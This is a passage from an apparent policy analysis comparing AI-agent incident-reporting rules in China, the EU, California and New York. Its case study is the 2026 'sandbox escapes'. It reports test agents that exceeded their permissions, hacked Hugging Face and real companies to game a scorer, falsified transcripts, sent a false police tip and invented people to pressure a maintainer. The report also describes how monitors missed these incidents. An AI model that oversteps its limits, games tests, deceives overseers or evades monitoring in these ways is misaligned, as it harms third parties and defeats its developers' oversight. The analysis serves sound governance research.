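- a leak of more than a million people's personal information
- disruption to daily services for more than 100,000 people
- an outage of more than ten minutes across a whole piece of critical infrastructure

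The next grade up starts at 20 million yuan or 10 million people's data, and the highest at 100 million yuan or 100 million people's data. If a faulty update to the phone maker's mailbox agent permanently deleted invoices and cost customers 6 million yuan, the phone maker would have four hours to report it. The same deadline would apply if the model or an attacker had caused the loss.

The CAC allows an operator that can't determine the cause or likely effects of an incident within four hours to first report only basic facts about the system, the incident, the harm and the measures taken. The operator must report the rest when it is available and submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident. The full report includes clues about possible attackers, attack paths and vulnerabilities. An operator could meet all these requirements without recording which model an agent was using,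 unless it came up in the analysis of the cause.

Huld lists fines of 50,000 to 50 million yuan for failing to report. Operators that report late, lie or conceal an incident face heavier penalties if this leads to serious harm. The CAC may reduce or waive liability for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. China's Cybersecurity Law restricts how officials may use reported information and requires them to protect trade secrets. But a report can lead to an investigation into how the company handles data, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to check its compliance before relying on leniency.

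### An agent that breaks a rule but nothing else

Suppose the mailbox agent gives itself administrator rights on a company's server. It reads nothing and changes nothing else, and a technician removes the rights the next morning.

The company almost certainly has no duty to report this under the Chinese measures. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* sets out the definition in Article 12, under which an event must both harm networks, systems, data or applications and have an adverse impact on the nation, society or the economy. A regulator could argue that a server with a secret administrator is already harmed. That might satisfy the first condition but not the second, and the event would still fall far below the 5 million yuan threshold.

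TC260's guide is slightly more flexible, because an assessor could classify the event as an improper operation. The grade would depend on the service, the loss and the social harm. If the event caused no loss or social harm, it would probably be Level 4, so a provider that followed the guide would mention it in a routine report.

Framework 3.0 describes an agent taking permissions without authorisation as a warning sign, even if no damage follows. Chinese companies therefore have official advice to watch for this behaviour, but regulators may not hear about it until an agent damages something.

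### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Act doesn't translate this into days. The EU code of practice does, for the developers who sign it:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
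- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

Developers must report an incident if they know or have good reason to suspect that their model was involved, even indirectly. The deadline is counted from when they learn of the model's involvement, which may be long after the damage. To find out sooner, they have to follow police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to contact them.

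An initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any recommendations for the authorities. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis with the inputs the model received and the outputs that contributed to the harm. This analysis is much more useful for understanding an agent than the Chinese list of attack paths, but only if somebody kept the records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses that such evidence is easily lost or overwritten before a developer knows about the incident. The code requires signatories to keep their incident files for five years, but this doesn't help if the agent's original log is already gone.

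Reporting an incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, and the Act obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets. The duty to report has applied since August 2025. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

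How serious an incident must be to require a report is still in dispute. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't list cybersecurity breaches separately. The code does, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict. A developer whose model copied its weights to an outside server without hurting anyone could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, although this would be a risky argument for a signatory to make.

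This uncertainty has already mattered. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Regulators can evidently learn of some incidents without a formal report, but they are less likely to learn of those that stay out of the news.

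Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to national market surveillance authorities. They must report within 15 days, or within ten for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the underlying rules on high-risk systems, so Article 73 has practically nothing to apply to until December 2027. The guidance is also still a draft, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

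### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

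The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's deception of its developer, which requires no injury but must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

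A report covers when the incident happened, why it qualifies, what occurred and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. California exempts the reports from its public records law. The office may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and from 2027 it will publish anonymised annual summaries. The public can also report incidents. Unusually, large developers must regularly send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, even when no incident has occurred.

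New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline, giving large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed agents unusually directly. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law.

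President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

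Internal teams and auditors can't replace incident reports. An auditor might discover that a company failed to report an incident to California, but only months later, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese reporting measures | Network operators | Harm at or above the "relatively serious" grade | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | Sector regulator and police, the department's cyberspace office, or the provincial cyberspace office | In force |
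| TC260's response guide | Providers of generative AI services | Content, data and security incidents | Immediately for Levels 1 to 3 | Regulators | Guidance |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Infrastructure disruption, serious cyber breach, death or other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and national authorities | Voluntary, but the Act's own duty is in force |
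| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | Awaiting the high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Three kinds of harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | In force |
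| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Damage and behaviour as triggers

Broadly, Chinese regulators want to know how much damage an incident did to networks and society, while some Western regulators also want to know when a model deceives its developer or escapes, before anybody is hurt. However, the Western rules cover much less behaviour than the table suggests.

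Reporting duties differ by jurisdiction if a model copies its weights to a rented server during development and its developer finds and deletes the copy the same evening. In China, the developer probably has nothing to report, unless the authorities treat the weights as important data. A signatory of the EU code has five days to report the incident. In California, the copying alone isn't a critical safety incident because nobody died or was injured. If the model also falsified its activity log to hide the transfer, and the developer concludes that this deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days to report it.

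An agent that ignores an order to stop but does no damage doesn't clearly trigger a report under any of these rules. The EU code requires signatories to assess loss of control but doesn't list it among the events with a reporting deadline. California lists loss of control only where it causes death or injury. The Western advantage is therefore limited to two fairly narrow kinds of conduct, a model's escape and its deception. The sandbox escapes of July 2026 are the first serious test of these rules.

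Chinese rules are better at catching large, ordinary failures. A Chinese regulator would hear within hours about the mailbox agent that destroyed 6 million yuan worth of invoices, but the incident would fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophe. In Europe, the model's developer might have to report it within 15 days as serious harm to property. The phone maker wouldn't have to report it under the AI Act because sorting mail isn't a high-risk use.

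The closest European equivalents of the Chinese cybersecurity measures are Europe's cybersecurity and privacy rules, rather than its AI rules. Europe's data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report the loss of personal data, and the NIS2 Directive requires many important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant cyber incident. Like the Chinese measures, these rules cover harm whether or not an AI system caused it. China has no equivalent of the duty in Europe's AI rules for a developer to report what its model did.

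Reporting rules are easier to enforce when they are triggered by harm. An inspector can count the minutes of an outage or the number of people in a leaked database, and can check whether losses exceeded 5 million yuan. But the developer is the first to judge whether a deception "materially" increases catastrophic risk, and usually has the only copy of the evidence. Still, if regulators wait for harm, they lose most of the early warning. If an agent has learned to falsify its logs, they would much rather find out when it hides a failed software test than after it has hidden a bank transfer.

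### Incidents that nobody has to report

The largest gap is probably near misses. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, such as when a firewall blocks a model from sending out its own weights. A signatory has to include patterns of near misses in its report on a related serious incident, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report. A blocked attempt isn't an incident under the Chinese measures because it does no harm. California might receive a report of the attempt if it involved deception.

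It would make more sense to require companies to report near misses in which a safeguard failed and luck prevented harm, such as when a technician happened to be looking at the right screen, than to require them to report every near miss. If the phone maker's 20 million mailbox agents each ran into a permission limit once a month, regulators would get 20 million useless reports a month about a system that was working as intended. Reports would also need to be confidential, and aviation offers a precedent. American pilots can report their own near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and get some protection from penalties in return.

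Incidents inside a company are harder for the law to reach. European law is particularly confusing on this point:

- EU AI Act's *Recital 115* expects a report if "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and the code covers a model's whole life. It even counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model.
- Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. There is an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this normally means a planned trial, and an agent that breaks out of a laboratory isn't taking part in one.

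A recital helps to interpret a law but can't override an article, so the case for reporting is stronger when the model, or an earlier version of it, is already on sale. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its model's break-in at Hugging Face but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office has been looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

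California covers internal use more clearly because developers must state in each report whether it played a part. China's AI rules largely exempt research, according to AI Safety in China's summary of a *Science* article by Chinese legal and industry experts. China's cybersecurity measures do apply to a laboratory's network, but they seem to require the laboratory to report only incidents that affect its own operations. If its agent breaks into another company's server and damages it, that company must report the incident within four hours without knowing who was responsible. The laboratory could identify its agent as the attacker but may not have to report the incident.

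Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a developer in Hangzhou cannot see what a copy of its model does in a hospital in Lyon. The EU code asks developers to give users, and companies that modify the model, a way to report problems, but this works only if they know about it and choose to use it. The Chinese approach works better here because the duty to report falls on whoever runs the network, regardless of who trained the model. It does not cover people who run an agent on a laptop at home, although the CAC's reporting hotline, 12387, also takes calls from individuals.

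Even a prompt and complete report usually stays in the jurisdiction that receives it. Chinese reports go to the CAC and the police, European reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, and Californian reports may go to the federal government. None of these rules requires anyone to warn a foreign government. If an open model begins deleting backups in Shenzhen, a company in Munich that uses the same model may not learn of the problem until it loses its own backups.

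Multinational companies partly link the two reporting systems. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so a Chinese developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe must report incidents to Brussels. Foreign companies that run networks in China must likewise report to the CAC. A company active in both markets may be the only one that knows what each government has been told. Confidentiality encourages companies to report, but it also makes it harder for officials on the two sides to compare reports.

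## The July 2026 sandbox escapes under both sets of rules

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. Only OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, though press reports tend to group all these cases as sandbox escapes. Anthropic's agents had internet access because of a configuration mistake, and AISI had given its agents access on purpose.

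### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards in its commercial products in order to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that the company never planned to release caused most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part. The technical report from OpenAI gives these dates:

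- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator rights over an internal software service. They took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July.
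- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** Another monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It went public the next day.

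Hugging Face found the intruder within days. OpenAI took eight days from the first break-in to do so, or almost eight weeks from when the agents' messages were first seen. An attack on its own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that agents had been communicating, although another team had seen it in May.

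The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents could read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials from a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

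OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 that joined the message board and 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. METR believes the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't, and most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed.

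OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It also locked away the model's weights and restricted network access from its test systems.

### Cases at Anthropic, AISI and Moonshot AI

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three cases, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

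In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

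Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, because it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. It withdrew much of that defence on 9 September. Its follow-up found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

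AISI caught its incident much sooner. On 28 July, three days after the activity had started, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI shut down every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI has since begun to tighten internet access and introduce monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

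Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder behaviour on 9 October. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and run commands on a server with a basic flaw. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but in one July case Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Anthropic briefed the White House, and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

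The evidence on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is weaker. In August Frontier Security, an American company, said that the Chinese model had left a sandbox during a test of its defensive skills. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model reached the internet and copied the answers but didn't break into anyone's systems. The sandbox used free software from AISI. In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), AISI said that Frontier had offered no evidence and had configured the tool badly. Moonshot didn't immediately comment. Frontier's account is plausible, but it comes from one company that had left the connection open by mistake.

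### The OpenAI case, rule by rule

Chinese rules didn't govern OpenAI's test, so the Chinese answers below assume both companies were in China. "Clear" means a text covers the event, "arguable" means a lawyer could plausibly take either side, and "absent" means no rule applied.

| | Chinese documents | Western documents |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of loss of control | Clear in Framework 3.0, issued two months later | Arguable under the EU code and SB 53 |
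| Permission rule broken | Clear under the Implementation Opinions, which carry no penalties | Arguable under NIST's voluntary controls; absent in the AI Act |
| Required record | Clear for network logs; absent for the agents' reasoning | Absent, because Article 12 of the AI Act hasn't started |
| Required test that would have foreseen it | Absent | Arguable under the EU code |
| Duty to report | Arguable, within four hours | Arguable, by 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California |

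**Definition.** Framework 3.0's reported cases include models that left an isolated test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores. TC260 presumably had the July escapes in mind, so the close match is poor evidence that its definition would have covered them if it had been written beforehand. Version 2.0, which was current in July, already had a principle on preventing loss of control, but it is debatable whether that principle applies to a laboratory test.

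Under the EU code, the question is whether OpenAI lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down its models. OpenAI cleaned up after them on 5 July, but they were back on the internet three days later, so its control does not seem to have been reliable. OpenAI can say that it stopped them once it understood what was happening. Under California's law, the agents' evasion of their developer fits one kind of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the law also requires a risk of catastrophic harm, and the actual harm was far smaller.

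**Permissions.** The Implementation Opinions of May 2026 forbid an agent from going beyond what its user has authorised. Nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to the task. In its guide to deploying agents, issued a week before the break-in, TC260 told organisations to control permissions strictly. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for an internal service, which would have been hard to defend under that guide.

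NIST's principle of least privilege supports the same conclusion, though OpenAI had tried to limit what the login could do. Microsoft's draft code forbids this kind of workaround, but it appeared in September and covers only Microsoft's own models. The AI Act's rules on human oversight haven't taken effect and wouldn't cover this kind of research.

**Records.** OpenAI kept much more than any law required, including the agents' written reasoning. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. At first, neither company had a link between the two sets of records. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder did but could not tell who it belonged to, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that five days passed before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. China's new identity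 codes would have helped only if the agents had presented them, and these agents were using other people's accounts.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, by making one command look like another. Both sets of rules cover in detail how long to keep logs but include very little about restricting the agent's access to them.

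The numerical pass marks in China's tests cover what a model writes, so they wouldn't have caught the escapes. The EU code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess loss of control, but ExploitGym, which caused the accident, was itself a safety test. A capability test can't give much warning about what happens during the test itself.

A better test would give agents an impossible task and check whether they stop. Anthropic has added such a test to its pre-release testing, after admitting that its earlier tests hadn't anticipated its own incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI also had three warnings before 8 July without any new test. A rule requiring it to suspend testing after the first unauthorised internet access would probably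 have helped more than another benchmark.

**Reporting.** The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI signed the code, so any report was due by 25 July. Its public post on 21 July doesn't count as a report to the AI Office. Whether OpenAI owed a report depends partly on which model carried out which part of the attack. The research model was never for sale, and the AI Act excludes research before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so the argument for a duty to report is strongest for its part of the attack, which was the smaller one. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August.

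California's rule could apply only through its clause on deception, because nobody was hurt. The falsified transcripts are evidence of deception, but OpenAI could argue that the agents falsified them to fool a scorer, not to escape the company's controls, and that the agents hadn't materially increased catastrophic risk. If the clause did apply and the reporting period began on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. New York's rule hadn't yet taken effect.

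In China, the duty to report would fall mainly on the victim, which would have four hours to do so if the harm was serious enough. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for its losses, but the company went to the police voluntarily. The same threshold for harm would apply to the damage inside OpenAI's network.

The other cases fit the rules even less well. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 29 July, a day before it published. Rep. Casar's office later pressed the company in a letter on what it had disclosed to any government body. AISI neither built the models nor sold a service, so duties on developers and providers do not apply to it. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem.

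### The same agents on an open-weight Chinese model

Suppose a security company in Rotterdam downloads Kimi K3's weights and runs the same kind of test on its own servers, and the agents break into another European company. The behaviour still clearly fits Framework 3.0, but the framework has no force there. The EU code's definition becomes harder to apply, because the Dutch company can switch off its copy but Moonshot can't.

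OpenAI could quarantine its research model within days because it held every copy, but Moonshot could only ask people to install a corrected version. This is the most important practical difference between the two cases. Cyber Security News (2026) notes that the version in Frontier's test was the same one that anyone could download. It also reports that Kimi K3 scored well below leading American models on offensive cybersecurity, which lowers the immediate danger, but Moonshot still cannot recall downloaded copies.

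Responsibility for permissions and records would shift almost entirely to the Dutch company, and Moonshot would have no transcripts. The Dutch company would clearly have gone against NIST's advice if it gave the agents more access than they needed, but no binding AI rule would cover its test. China would not require the model to be tested beforehand, because its content standard covers public services. Whether Europe would require testing is arguable, and depends on whether the model has systemic risk and whether Moonshot has placed it on the market. The voluntary American pre-release checks don't currently cover Chinese open-weight models, according to Cyber Security News.

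The Chinese reporting duty would apply only if the attack reached a network in China. In Europe, the victim might have to report under cybersecurity or privacy law. Moonshot might also have to report to the AI Office, but only after it learned that its model was involved. The Dutch company would know first, but the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models wouldn't apply to it unless it had modified the model so heavily that it counted as a new provider.

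Frontier's test was a small version of this arrangement, with a Chinese model, an American tester and British software. AISI blamed the tester's settings, while the tester stressed the model's lack of guardrails. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-written database entry, describes the case as one that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't. It also places the test in the UK, although AISI says it took no part. Regulators will have trouble deciding who should have reported a test if public databases conflict on who ran it.

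Open weights also helped in July. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then finished the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A rule barring Western companies from using Chinese open models would have prevented this.

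### How common such incidents are

The published rates differ widely. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or 8%, which is almost 2,000 times as high. For Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine runs in 43, or 21%.

These numbers measure different things. Anthropic counted a broad set of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, while AISI counted attempts at one hard challenge with the internet connection open. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going outside the task as the only way to succeed. None of the rates applies to an office agent that sorts mail with its normal safeguards on. The October cases are closer to ordinary work because some happened during Anthropic's internal use, but the company called them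 much less severe.

The number of incidents found also depends on how thorough the search is. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because the search relied on Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts, and in a separate experiment one type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. OpenAI set the limits of METR's review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July, and METR says that the earlier training incidents were outside its scope.

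Disclosure is uneven too. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that the first two announcements did "not establish an industry pattern". Meta has since disclosed a case, but four organisations that looked for incidents and published what they found are still a poor sample of everyone who runs agents. A company that never searched its records would look safer than Anthropic because it would have nothing to report.

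The shortage of Chinese cases is especially hard to interpret. Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face this type of risk. Capability may be part of the explanation, but it isn't the only condition. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba had earlier reported that an experimental agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency without permission, although its task didn't require it, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Chinese laboratories may have had fewer incidents than American ones, looked for them less, or published less about them, and there isn't enough public evidence to distinguish these explanations.

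To produce a meaningful rate, companies would have to count the same kind of event over a known number of comparable runs and let outsiders repeat the search. In September, Anthropic agreed to give METR access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. No comparable review covers the companies that have disclosed nothing.

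## Proposals for shared standards and warning channels

Companies can compare incidents only if they count the same events and trust each other's figures. Chinese and Western specialists have made some progress on agreeing which events to count, mostly at meetings in Singapore. Their governments have done less. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they haven't said publicly which incidents they would report through it.

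### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is the broadest joint document on the subject. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and the lead writers wrote it up after a meeting in May. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI working group, sat on its steering committee with Yoshua Bengio. Other contributors included Hu Naying of CAICT and staff from Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the EU AI Office. They all took part as individuals, so the text doesn't commit any government or company, but several help to write or apply the rules at home.

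The section on loss of control uses the International AI Safety Report's strict definition, which is much narrower than the Chinese term for agents that exceed their limits. Casper and Mindermann recommend tracking early signs that a laboratory can measure, such as agents that replicate themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software that runs them. Researchers can therefore measure the same behaviour without first agreeing on what "loss of control" means. Casper and Mindermann caution that these are separate abilities and don't show that today's systems could escape permanently.

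A companion report on agents sets out ten principles:

- **Design:** least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, resilience to attackers and stability in groups of agents.
- **Operation:** assurance while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, legibility and human oversight.

For each principle, the companion report describes the rules in jurisdictions including China, the United States, the EU and Singapore. It finds that some principles are easier to apply than others, and that groups of agents are among the least settled subjects.

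The Consensus sets research priorities and isn't a policy document. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which published a brief in September 2026, also has a mandate to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. It can help governments describe a risk in the same terms, but it can't tell a company when to report an incident.

### The China–US dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the US saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic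 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the aim was to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That aim covers misuse but not agents that attack without being told to. China Daily reported that the two sides next discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

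After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. They match closely, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". The next exchange was due in November.

The American and Chinese descriptions of the November agenda overlap. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A more detailed article by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, carried by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, said the two sides could discuss which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, which incidents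 to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement matters for armed forces but doesn't cover a civilian agent that breaks into a company's server. By early December there was no public account of a separate November exchange on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

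### Standards bodies and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese and Western engineers also meet in three international bodies that could write the technical parts of an agreement:

- **ISO/IEC** works through national delegations. Its joint subcommittee on AI, in which both China and the United States take part, wrote the vocabulary standard with the very broad definition of an agent. Its standards are voluntary and usually take years.
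- **The ITU** is a UN agency whose members are governments, though companies also take part. This makes it attractive to countries that want the UN at the centre and less attractive to Washington. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed the ITU among bodies it criticised for promoting burdensome rules or giving way to Chinese influence.
- **The IETF** has no national votes. Engineers take part as individuals and look for "rough consensus". China Mobile's security benchmark for agents is a draft there, and OAuth, which NIST is considering for agents, is an IETF standard.

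China's premier also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate AI development and governance and help developing countries gain access to the technology. By September 2026, a foreign reporter at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing described such an organisation as recently established, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The reporter asked whether the narrow channel with Washington meant that China had moved toward the American approach. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel, and Xinhua reported that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

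The United States objects partly on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the country rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A Western government might also worry that the host country would shape the organisation's staff and agenda, or that the organisation would duplicate the UN's work. China answers that developing countries have little say in groups such as the G7. That is a fair point about membership, but it doesn't settle who would write the standards. Existing committees could publish a list of agent behaviours without a new organisation.

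### Singapore's framework for agents as a common reference

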